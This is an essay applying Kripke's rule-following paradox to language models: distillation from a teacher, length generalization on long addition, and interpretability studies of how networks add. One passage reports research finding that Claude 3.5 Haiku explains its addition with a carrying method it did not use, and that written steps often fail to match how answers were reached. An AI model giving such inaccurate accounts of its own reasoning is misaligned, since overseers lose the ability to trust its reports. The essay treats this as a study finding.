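A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, if someone had asked Jones for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. According to the dispositional reply, this is the fact the skeptic wanted. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum, and to mean quus is to be disposed to answer with the "quum". The reply goes beyond Jones's record, because she has dispositions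 about sums nobody ever set her. Kripke made three objections to it.

**Dispositions are finite.** Some numbers have so many digits that Jones would die before anyone finished reading them to her. The skeptic can therefore drop the threshold of 57 and define a function that equals plus for all the numbers Jones could take in and equals 5 for all others. Her dispositions fit plus and this function equally well.

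Simon Blackburn replies that even a glass has infinitely many dispositions, since it would break if struck at any of countless places and angles. It would also break near another star, although it would decay long before it got there. For Blackburn, perhaps Jones would give the sum of two gigantic numbers in the same sense. Boghossian answers that the glass could break near another star and still be the same kind of glass, whereas Jones couldn't handle the gigantic numbers without becoming a very different kind of creature.

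C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested that Jones has the disposition but lacks the means to show it. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if dropped. Boghossian, following Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, points out that the packing is outside the glass, whereas the limits on what Jones can take in are part of her mind.

A more ambitious repair appeals to the answers Jones would give under ideal conditions, with a larger brain and a much longer life. Kripke objects that nobody knows what Jones would do with such a brain. She might go insane, or follow a rule like quus. One could stipulate that the improved Jones carries out her present intentions about "+", but then the answer depends on whether she now intends to add, which is the point in dispute. Boghossian notes that not knowing what Jones would do with a larger brain doesn't show that the dispositional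 theory is false. He objects instead that what Jones means has to depend on Jones roughly as she is. A Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a Bentley when both are going at full speed, and the fact that it could do so with a Ferrari's power doesn't give it the ability now.

Jones's method of adding offers a better line of defense. She works column by column, and each step needs only two digits and whatever she carried from the previous column, however long the numbers are. So perhaps one part of her mind holds the procedure for adding, and her limits belong to other parts, such as memory. Computer scientists describe a Turing machine, an idealized computer, in this way, with a table of rules separate from the tape that stores the numbers. Boghossian replies that the part of the brain that holds the procedure will itself fail after enough steps, and that saying which procedure it follows is no easier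 than saying what Jones means. Its actual operation fits both "repeat for every column" and "repeat until the point of failure, then stop", so the defense works only if the failure doesn't count as part of the procedure.

**Dispositions include dispositions to err.** A person who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19 and 115 to 68 + 57. If her answers define what she means, she means some function other than plus and has never made a mistake, though we would like to say that she means plus and adds badly. A defender of the dispositional theory can restrict it to answers given under good conditions, but, as Kripke pointed out, some people forget to carry even when well rested and undisturbed. Boghossian adds that good conditions vary between creatures, since some possible creature might add best in a noisy room after no sleep and still mean plus.

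In 2020 Jared Warren proposed a more careful version. It requires only that a clearheaded Jones give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and that the proportion of other answers shrink toward zero as she faces more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is consistent with Jones meaning a function like quus and answering wrongly nearly every time. Warren could fairly respond that the objection assumes what he denies, since on his view answering this way is enough to mean plus. But he still has to specify which conditions are normal without mentioning what Jones means.

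**Dispositions concern what Jones will say, while meaning concerns what she should say.** Kripke thought almost all the objections to the dispositional account came down to this one. In dimenerno's illustration, a scientist scans a speaker atom by atom, builds a copy and asks it for 68 + 57. If the copy says 125, this shows what the speaker would have said, which the skeptic never disputed. Boghossian finds this objection less convincing. Calling an answer incorrect may mean only that the word doesn't apply to it, without implying any obligation. And even if the concept of meaning is about what people ought to say, the property it picks out might still be a disposition. He thinks a more serious problem is that Jones's meaning plus by the word helps explain why she is disposed to say 125, and a disposition can't explain itself.

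Boghossian discusses a reply from Scott Soames that doesn't depend on defining meaning in terms of dispositions. Soames thinks the argument uses "determine" in two senses. Kripke may have shown that nobody could work out what Jones means from her other properties by reasoning alone. But those properties could still fix what she means, just as water is H₂O even though nobody could work that out by reasoning alone. Boghossian accepts the distinction but thinks the finitude objection survives it. If Jones would have the same dispositions whether she meant plus or its distant rival, then her dispositions don't fix which one she means, whatever anyone could work out by reasoning.

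### Machines and malfunction

The skeptic's argument might be weaker when applied to a machine. Jones could point to a calculator and explain that by "+" she means the function it computes. Kripke responded to this suggestion in his 1982 book and developed the response in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) reports in *Kripke on Functionalism*.

If Jones means the calculator's program, she has only offered more instructions, which the skeptic can reinterpret as before. If she means the physical object, its abilities are limited. Kripke began his lecture with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. They can add numbers of any length if they receive the digits in order from the right, because they have to remember only the carry. But no finite automaton can multiply numbers of every size. A Turing machine can, but it is an abstract program with unlimited storage,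 and any device built to run it will eventually run out of storage or break down.

Burgess illustrates this with a function called *nultiplication*. It gives the product when the inputs are below N and zero otherwise, where N is some number safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Every answer any calculator ever gives to a multiplication problem will also fit nultiplication.

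Saying that a calculator would multiply larger numbers if it didn't run out of storage or break down assumes a distinction between working and malfunctioning, and that distinction depends on which program the machine is meant to run. Kripke's examples are wires that melt and gears that slip. People normally count these as faults, but a programmer might have planned for the melting and built it into the design, so that "a machine that is 'malfunctioning' for me is behaving perfectly for him". Burgess notes that "This machine is malfunctioning" sounds like a description of a physical object, but the full claim is that it is malfunctioning as an implementation of a particular program. Once someone specifies the program, the physical facts settle whether the claim is true, but they don't determine which program to specify.

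Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that a minor addition to the usual account of computing solves the problem. Boghossian describes his example, which is a single wire. If each number is represented by that many electrical pulses, a wire that passes on every pulse computes the function that returns its input unchanged. Suppose the wire fails after the 57th pulse. Stabler says that it still computed that function, because it would have gone on passing pulses if normal conditions had lasted, and the physics of wires shows this. Boghossian replies that the word "normal" does the work. Someone could choose as normal a wire that conducts for 57 pulses and then doesn't. Judged by that choice, the wire computes this function:

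$$\text{Bent}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x < 58,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and a wire that kept on conducting would be the faulty one.

Stabler is surely right that people rarely have trouble telling what is normal for a wire, because wires have makers and users, and everyone knows roughly what they want. Kripke's harder case is a machine that "just fell from the sky". Nobody designed it to do anything, so there is no intended program to check it against. The human brain seems to be in this position unless a god designed it. Boghossian argues that natural selection doesn't provide a standard for arithmetic either, because it can't have favored one way of handling numbers too large for any human to take in.

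### A student whose weights no longer change

After training, developers freeze a model, which means that its weights stay the same while people use it. The weights and the program that runs them then fix a function:

$$f_\theta : \; c \;\mapsto\; p_S(\,\cdot \mid c;\theta),$$

which covers every context $c$ that the student can take in, Welsh ones included. If a student has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 8,000 of them, the number of possible contexts has more than 37,000 digits. For each of those contexts there is a fact about what the student would do, and almost all of them will never come up.

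Jones's past sums left open what she would say to 68 + 57, and anyone who wanted to say more had to make claims about her dispositions. A frozen student's dispositions can be inspected. No scientist can copy a speaker atom by atom, but a developer can copy a student by copying a file, ask the copy a Welsh question as many times as needed, and then delete it. So the student's behavior in Welsh is determinate even though its training data alone didn't determine it, which answers one part of the skeptic's challenge.

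The machine passage applies even at this level, though harmlessly. Different chips round numbers differently, so the same file can give slightly different probabilities on two machines, and a memory fault can corrupt a weight. Engineers call the corrupted output an error because they have chosen to judge the hardware against the file and the program. They agree on this standard and can check the output against it by running the file elsewhere.

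Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat a model's training data as the counterpart of Jones's past sums, and argue that a learned probability distribution gives no reason to expect that it will extend in the right way. The student's distribution does extend to Welsh in some way, but the weights don't supply a standard for calling that way right or wrong.

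Suppose the developer tries the frozen student on 1,000 Welsh questions to which T's answers would be guesses. The student gives a warning on 700 and states a guess as fact on 300. T would have warned on all 1,000, and T\* on none, so the student can be described as a copy of T with 300 errors or a copy of T\* with 700. It is also a perfect copy of a third possible teacher, one whose function is exactly $f_\theta$. Kripke's objection from error therefore applies: if the student's own outputs define which teacher it imitates, it always imitates this third one and never makes a mistake. That would hold in English too, however often it left out a warning that T had given. Saying that the student imitates whichever teacher it resembles most doesn't solve the problem, because the third teacher always matches it exactly. T is the closest match only if someone limits the candidates to T and T\*,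 and nothing in the weights sets that limit.

Idealizing the student doesn't help either. What it would do if its training had continued until it made no more errors depends on the additional data. More English data from T or T\* would still have led to the same student. Welsh answers from T would move it toward warning every time, and Welsh answers from T\* would move it toward never warning. So the ideal training run has to include a choice of teacher, just as Kripke's enlarged Jones needed an intention to add. Adding weights to the student would give a different student.

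The student's internal workings could give a more interesting answer. Suppose researchers found one mechanism in the weights that detects guesses in any language and raises the probability of a warning, and a separate one that sometimes interferes when the text is Welsh. Many people would then say that the student had learned T's rule but had a fault that affects it in Welsh. This is the defense based on Jones's procedure for adding, and it is stronger here because researchers can in principle find such mechanisms and switch them off one at a time. Finding them would also matter a great deal to anyone trying to repair the model. But someone who took T\* as the standard could accept the same findings about the mechanisms and call the interfering one the part that works, and the warnings that still appear in Welsh the fault.

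The student's case is easier than Jones's in two ways. First, the finitude objection loses much of its force, because T is a finite function with a limit on how much text it can take in. If the student's limit is at least as large, the student can reach every context in which T and T\* differ. Finitude is a problem only if the student is supposed to have learned a rule with no upper limit, such as addition or "warn whenever the answer is a guess". Second, the objection about what one should say is weaker. Jones expects whatever she means by "+" to justify her answer to herself, but we can predict a student's answers without supposing that it justifies them. Once someone has named T as the standard, we can check whether a particular Welsh answer departs from it by comparing two lists of probabilities.

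For Kripke, the designer's intention sets the standard for a calculator. A developer's intention likewise makes T the standard for the student, but it is less specific. The developer wrote or chose the training procedure and wanted a copy of T, but nobody wrote the function that training produced. Another developer could buy the same file for a Welsh quiz game in which the characters never admit doubt, and for that purpose the 700 warnings would be the defects. The standard therefore depends on something outside the network. Kripke also looks beyond the individual speaker in his own response to the skeptic, which relies on a community that corrects its members.

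## Long addition as a test of whether a model has learned a rule

Addition has a settled standard, while people can disagree about which standard applies to a student's Welsh answers. A researcher can train a network on short sums, give it longer ones and check every answer. This test won't satisfy Kripke's skeptic, who never questioned the arithmetic, but it shows what networks do beyond their training data.

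### Training sums in place of past sums

Barman and colleagues think language models put into practice Wittgenstein's idea that the use of a word fixes its meaning, since a model learns words only from the contexts in which they occur. Like Jones's past sums, the finite training data then fits more than one rule. Testing the model on new sums doesn't settle which one it learned, because those sums are also a finite list. The paper considers three possible solutions.

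Even if training gives the model a disposition that covers sums it has never seen, the skeptic says we would still need to know whether that disposition is for plus or for quus. Good probability estimates carry over to longer sums only if those sums follow the same distribution as the training sums, which the skeptic doubts. As with the frozen student, anyone can run the model on longer sums, but we can't tell from its answers which ones are mistakes.

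One could instead appeal to the inductive bias of transformers, the network design behind most language models, since they can in principle carry out any computable procedure. Barman and colleagues answer that this shows only that someone could program a transformer to add, not that one can learn new rules from examples.

In the third proposal, learning in the limit, a learner revises its guess as data arrive. It can judge a claim about all numbers with at most one change of mind, by assuming that the claim is true and switching to "false" at the first counterexample. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes the claim keeps the same meaning as the learner checks larger numbers, which the skeptic disputes. They add that the method fails for a learner whose sample $\sigma$ leaves it about equally confident in all cases outside the sample, so that $P(x\mid\sigma)\approx P(y\mid\sigma)$.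 That learner resembles the one that gave equal weight to every completion of the transfer set. Real networks favor some completions over others, so we can conclude little about them from this result.

Barman and colleagues also propose a practical sign of rule-following. If a model has learned the rule, its accuracy on longer sums should hold up or decline gradually as memory and precision run short. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy as evidence that it has learned only regularities in its training data.

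### Past the longest sum in training

To look for such a collapse, they trained small pretrained models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. They also tried giving the models extra structure. A "column decoder" supplies the digits sorted by column and writes the answer starting with the units digit. "Number features" add a numerical code to the text of each number. "Abacus" positions mark each digit's place so that columns line up, but they don't do the carrying.

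| Model and added structure | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, none | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number features | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
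| Qwen3-0.6B, number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, none | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Without added structure, two older models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only 30% and 36% of sums right at the lengths they were trained on, so their failure on longer sums is not evidence about generalization. In the other models, accuracy drops just past the longest trained length, whether that is 6 digits or 30.

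With number features, a simple readout recovered the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. But the model got almost nothing right on numbers three digits longer than those it was trained on. Barman and colleagues concede that longer sums test both whether a model can represent longer numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them, and that their readouts don't fully separate these abilities.

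The collapse can be avoided. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a standard transformer trained on two million sums of 1 to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. The researchers then had it answer sums one digit longer, trained it on 50,000 of its own answers, and repeated the process. It stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits, although nobody gave it correct answers to sums of more than 16 digits. Countless other functions match addition on sums of up to 16 digits, so this model's inductive bias must have favored addition, at least when extending the length one digit at a time.

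### The rule written out in the prompt

To test whether the models fail only because nobody has told them the rule, Barman and colleagues wrote one into the prompt. The rule is to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, put the ones digit of the sum at the front of an output string, remove the last digits from both numbers, and repeat until no digits are left. For 95 + 17, the output is "2" after the first step and "12" after the second, and the final carry makes it 112. The models had to write down the state at every step and then give the sum.

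The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, fell from 90% at 5 digits to 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%. At 5 digits, Qwen3-32B executed the rule correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct sums. In an appendix, however, the researchers report finding no correct executions even under more lenient scoring, so the 24 may be too high. Either way, the written steps did not produce most of the correct sums.

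Across lengths from 5 to 50 digits, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carry was right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote an output string of zeros and then gave the correct sum, 96460. Even so, at 35 digits its accuracy was 39% when the prompt included the rule and 26% when the prompt only asked for the sum. Perhaps the shrinking numbers helped the model keep its columns aligned.

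The researchers saw a similar gap between having a rule and carrying it out in 214 pairs of word problems. A model first wrote a formula for one problem, such as $(a-b-c)d$ for the income from selling the eggs left after some are eaten and some baked, and then applied it to a second problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas and solved 181 of the matching second problems, but only 90 when the largest numbers had 13 digits. It did about as badly on the same numbers without a formula of its own, so the main difficulty seems to be arithmetic with large numbers.

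Models can follow unfamiliar rules to some extent when the cases are short. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o and to Qwen, OLMo and Llama models without giving examples of correct output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, though performance varied widely.

### How far the strongest models can add

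Barman and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion weights and switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning. Their figures therefore don't carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, the models' accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, and its remaining errors came from not running code or miscopying the result.

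By October 2026, models had improved a great deal. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave newer models 20 sums at each of five lengths, with reasoning switched on and no mention of tools:

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
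| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Most of the misses by Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1,000 digits happened because the models ran out of room to write, which is not evidence that they followed a different rule. Each length was tested with 20 sums, so a difference of one or two sums means little.

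A model that uses a program to do a long addition gets an exact answer if it passes on the right numbers and copies the result correctly. The question of which rule produced the answer then applies to the program, much as it applied to the calculator Jones pointed to.

### A different rule

Barman and colleagues take the collapse to show that the models haven't learned the addition rule. The collapse could also mean that a network learned a different definite rule, or that it learned to add but makes mistakes.

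*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) gives the clearest case of a model learning a rule other than addition. Shintani trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which contain every combination of two digits and a carry that longer addition needs. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007 instead of 49+07.

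Shintani then trained networks on both formats and gave them real three-digit numbers. They still failed, because they treated the hundreds place as a signal that a carry had arrived. Let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the hundreds digits of the two numbers, and $c_2$ the carry from the tens. Addition and the network's approximate rule give these hundreds digits:

$$h_{\text{plus}} = (a_2 + b_2 + c_2) \bmod 10, \qquad h_{\text{flag}} = c_2.$$

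In training, $a_2$ and $b_2$ were always 0, so the two rules never disagreed. They disagree on 289 + 173, where the correct hundreds digit is 4 but the carry is 1. When Shintani added examples on which the rules disagree, the network came to prefer the correct digit. Adding the same amount of data without such examples did not change its preference. As with T and T\*, only data on which the two differ could rule one out.

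Kripke's objection that dispositions include dispositions to err applies here. If the network's dispositions define its rule, it follows the flag rule and makes no mistake in the hundreds place, and its answer to 289 + 173 is an error only because the researcher wanted addition.

### The right rule, carried out badly

Bie and colleagues found that in most errors the model had either shifted one number by a few places or mishandled a "close carry", where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits the way its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits.

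The close-carry errors looked largely like independent slips. If a model slips with probability $p$ at each of $n$ close carries, its chance of a correct sum is $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five is a close carry, so a model that slips on 1% of them would get $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ of 100-digit sums right but only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of 1,000-digit sums, even though it does the same thing in every column.

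This is a problem for Warren's version of the dispositional theory, which requires correct answers in the overwhelming majority of cases. The model meets that condition if each column counts as a case, but not if each long sum does. So the theory doesn't settle whether the model adds until it is clear what counts as a case.

The slips could also come from a model that only estimates the size of each column's total. Such a model would make most of its errors near the border between 9 and 10, where close carries lie. The errors therefore fit both a model that adds but sometimes slips and one that follows an approximate method that usually agrees with addition.

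Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain collapse by small errors that build up as a network reads a long text, until they cross a threshold and a wrong token comes out. For a sum of length $c$, they predict the accuracy

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right),$$

where $r$ measures the noise, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete version. Accuracy stays near 1 for short sums and then drops. Raju and Netrapalli found that this matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on addition and on several other tasks. So a collapse after a long run of near-perfect results can come from noise alone, which weakens the practical sign that Barman and colleagues proposed.

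But noise doesn't explain Raju and Netrapalli's own results well. They found small values of $q$, for which the formula can't take accuracy from 94% to 0.1% when the numbers get only one or two digits longer. Noise also wouldn't explain why the drop comes just past the longest trained length.

The formula also failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fit once the prompt made the model follow a fixed algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model may use different methods for different lengths. If so, "the right rule with slips" may describe the model at some lengths but not others.

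### No rule

The third possibility, that the network has learned no rule, is hard to state precisely because a frozen network's answers always fit some function. "No rule" has to mean something like there being no description of the network's answers on longer numbers that is much shorter than a list of those answers. Whether a description is short depends on the vocabulary, as with grue, but in practice researchers can look for simple patterns in the errors and fail to find any. The collapse when a single leading zero is added seems to be such a case, unless a closer study finds a pattern in the wrong answers.

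On this view, the network's dispositions don't pick out any rule worth naming, so they can't make its answers correct or mistaken. Arithmetic still provides a standard, by which 900 is the wrong answer to 289 + 173 whether or not the network was following a rule when it gave that answer.

### Inside networks that add

Error patterns alone may not distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have studied the mechanisms models use to add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier findings into evidence for general algorithms and evidence for a "bag of heuristics".

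The clearest algorithm comes from small networks trained on modular addition, the kind used on a clock, where the count starts again after a fixed number $p$. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, one such network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. A single circle gives neighboring answers nearly the same score, so the network uses several that turn at different speeds. In simplified form, its score for a candidate answer $c$ to $a + b$ is

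$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over the speeds. The right answer scores highest on every circle, and the others cancel out. But modular addition has only $p^2$ possible sums, so this network never faces the problem of longer numbers.

Larger models contain related mechanisms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for sums about hours, days and months. Asked which month comes eight months after June, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers don't assume that other models work this way. In Qwen3-4B, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a column's sum and its incoming carry became readable together in the later layers.

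*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with heuristics. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it didn't use. Qwen3-32B similarly writes wrong steps but gives correct sums, so a model's written steps are weak evidence about the rule behind its answer, whether the steps are right or wrong. The paper also cites work on Llama-3 in which each heuristic was active only for a limited range of numbers, which would lead to errors outside that range.

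In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained to multiply with spaces between the digits of its answers formed an explicit internal representation of the carry. The researchers suggest that large models rely on heuristics instead because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model may have a sound method even if researchers find a crude heuristic in it, because several crude heuristics can together make a sound method, as they do for 36 + 59. They add that a model that fails may still have a sound mechanism that is inactive, wrongly applied or outweighed by others. In one study they cite, a model failed almost completely at balancing parentheses until researchers strengthened its reliable mechanisms, which raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

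That kind of experiment could distinguish between some of the explanations for addition. If strengthening a carry mechanism restored accuracy on long sums, "adds, but something interferes" would be a better description than "no rule". If the network had only the flag rule in the hundreds place, there would be no carry mechanism to strengthen. So far, much of the work on mechanisms has studied short sums answered in one step, but accuracy collapses on long ones.

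### What a finite test can prove

Mohsenvand proved two results, checked by computer, about when testing can settle what a network does at every length. The first is negative. Suppose that at each step a network can read its earlier steps, as models do when they reason in writing. Then for any finite set of tests, some network passes all of them and still fails on a longer run. The proof builds one that looks up the right answer with a margin $R$ over the wrong one, and adds a disturbance in favor of the wrong one:

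$$\text{disturbance} = \frac{4Rk}{3M + 5 + n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens so far, $k$ is how many of them are inputs, and $M$ is the length of the longest test. During testing $k \le n \le M$, so $4k$ is at most $3M + n$ and the disturbance stays below $R$. On a long enough run the disturbance exceeds $R$, and the network gives a wrong answer. This builds quus into a transformer, with the threshold just beyond the longest test. The construction doesn't show that training would ever produce such a network.

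The positive result applies when each step reads only a small part of the problem. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to add one column at a time, seeing only the carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. The carry can be blank or 1, and each digit can be blank or 0 to 9, so there are $2 \times 11 \times 11 = 242$ possible views. Testing confirmed that the model is right on all 242, so it is right in every column of every sum, however long. The proof also relies on an ordinary program that moves from column to column and stops at the end. The skeptic can still ask which rule the program follows, but the network's own table cannot contain a rival to addition, because every case in it has been tested.

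## What could make it true that a student imitates one teacher and not another

Mohsenvand could test the adding network on all 242 of its views, and arithmetic had already fixed the right answer to each. A developer can't do the same for a student prompted in Welsh, because there are far too many Welsh prompts to try, and T and T\* set different standards for the answers. The claim "the student imitates T" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the student learned from T's outputs, that it will do what T would do, or that its departures from T are mistakes. Six kinds of fact might make such a claim true, and most of them have counterparts in the debate about Jones.

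### What the student does, region by region

In the earlier example, the frozen student gave a warning on 700 of 1,000 Welsh guesses. Suppose 400 of these questions are about mathematics, 200 about medicine and 400 about other subjects. The student warns on every mathematics question, on no medicine question, and on 300 of the rest. It matches T on the Welsh questions about mathematics, T\* on those about medicine, and neither teacher on the rest.

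So "70% like T" is a poor description of this student. The overall figure also depends on what people ask. If $w_r$ is the share of questions that fall in region $r$, and $m_r$ is the share of those on which the student warns, its match with T is

$$M_T = \sum_r w_r\, m_r .$$

On the test questions this is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.7$. For a Welsh health service whose users' questions are 10% mathematics, 80% medicine and 10% other subjects, it is $0.1 + 0 + 0.075 = 0.175$, although the student's weights are the same.

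Someone could object that the regions are arbitrary, because any student will match T perfectly in one region and T\* perfectly in the other if the first contains the questions on which it warned and the second contains the rest. But the developer can choose the regions before looking at the answers and then check them on new questions. A division by topic may pass this check, but a division by what the student happened to say doesn't predict its answer to a new question.

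Kripke's objection from error still applies, because a description of what the student does doesn't identify any of it as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Henry Jackman thinks Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each word to a single disposition, and that a theory based on all of a speaker's dispositions together could survive them. The student does have other relevant dispositions, such as withdrawing its unhedged answer when a user asks in Welsh "Are you sure?" The withdrawal looks like treating the answer as a mistake, but it is one more output, and a possible teacher that states guesses as facts and withdraws them when challenged would produce it too.

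### Where the outputs came from

Every answer in the transfer set came from T, and T\* never existed. A skeptic will say this is irrelevant to what the student is doing, since T\* would have produced exactly the same weights. Many philosophers of language deny the principle behind this objection. In Hilary Putnam's example, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people there have been talking about.

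Philosophers call this view externalism, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply it to language models. They imagine that Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants' tracks happened to form the same sentence, they would not refer to anyone. Luke's sentence refers to Peano because his use of the name has a history leading back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence also received a word with that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community, and whether it has even the undemanding intention to use words as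 that community does.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to remove the need for such an intention. Koch starts from Kripke's own theory of names, in which someone first fixes what a name refers to, for instance by naming a baby, and other people then pass the name along. Kripke thought that each person who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor.

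Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, and takes the purpose of the intention to preserve a word's reference to be keeping later uses in line with earlier ones. A person who has already learned a name usually forms no intention about its reference, and keeps that reference unless they decide to change it. Something must secure continuity when the name is first learned, but Koch argues that training does this in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts do.

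Koch's argument is about names and similar terms, but it seems to fit distillation even better, since the loss directly rewards the student for reproducing T's outputs. It also directly answers the objection from error. T is a real model with a definite output for every Welsh prompt, so any departure from that output is an error, however common. The possible teacher that matches the student exactly is ruled out because it supplied no data. Likewise, a scribe who skips a line has made a faulty copy of the manuscript on the desk, even though the copy perfectly matches a manuscript that could have existed.

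Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the externalist argument. They use "weak deference" for the idea that a word gets its usual meaning simply because its user picked it up from a community that uses it that way. They reply that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer, as Kripke said, and that models trained to predict tokens intend at most to predict tokens. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model's words refer. It is less serious for imitation, because something can be a copy without intending anything, as a photocopy is.

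But the objection does show that contact with T isn't enough to make a student imitate T. A developer could reverse the sign of the loss, so that the student is trained to avoid T's answers. That student would have had the same contact with T without imitating it. Koch accepts that someone could train a system to depart from human usage. The relevant history therefore has to include how the training used the outputs, as well as where they came from.

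A further difficulty is that the loss rewards agreement with T only on the transfer set. A model that has picked up the name "Peano" can go on using it in the same way in any sentence, but T and T\* differ on what counts as "the same way" for warnings in Welsh. A defender of the historical view can answer that T settles this. That is a good answer about which standard applies, but it doesn't help predict the student's behavior, since a student with the right history can still do anything in Welsh. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related objection to Koch's account, that a bare historical line from a word back to an object makes reference look too thin.

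### Which teacher the history leads back to

The historical view has to specify what the teacher was, which is difficult. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, illustrates the problem with Putnam's example. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because XYZ has no part in the history of the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word in the presence of H₂O. Ostertag also considers whether deference to chemists, who would not call pure oxygen "water", could settle the reference. But chemists use "water" for different things in different experiments, and history alone doesn't determine which of these uses everyone else defers to.

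T\* is like XYZ, since it never existed and history rules it out. The teacher's settings are like oxygen. Companies often run a model with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's question that tells the model how to behave. Suppose the system prompt contained the earlier collection script's instruction, "say so if you are unsure", without which T rarely gives warnings. Both T and T with that prompt were present in the history of every stored answer, so history rules out neither. A Welsh answer without a warning is a faithful copy if the teacher is T alone, but probably an error if the teacher is T with the prompt.

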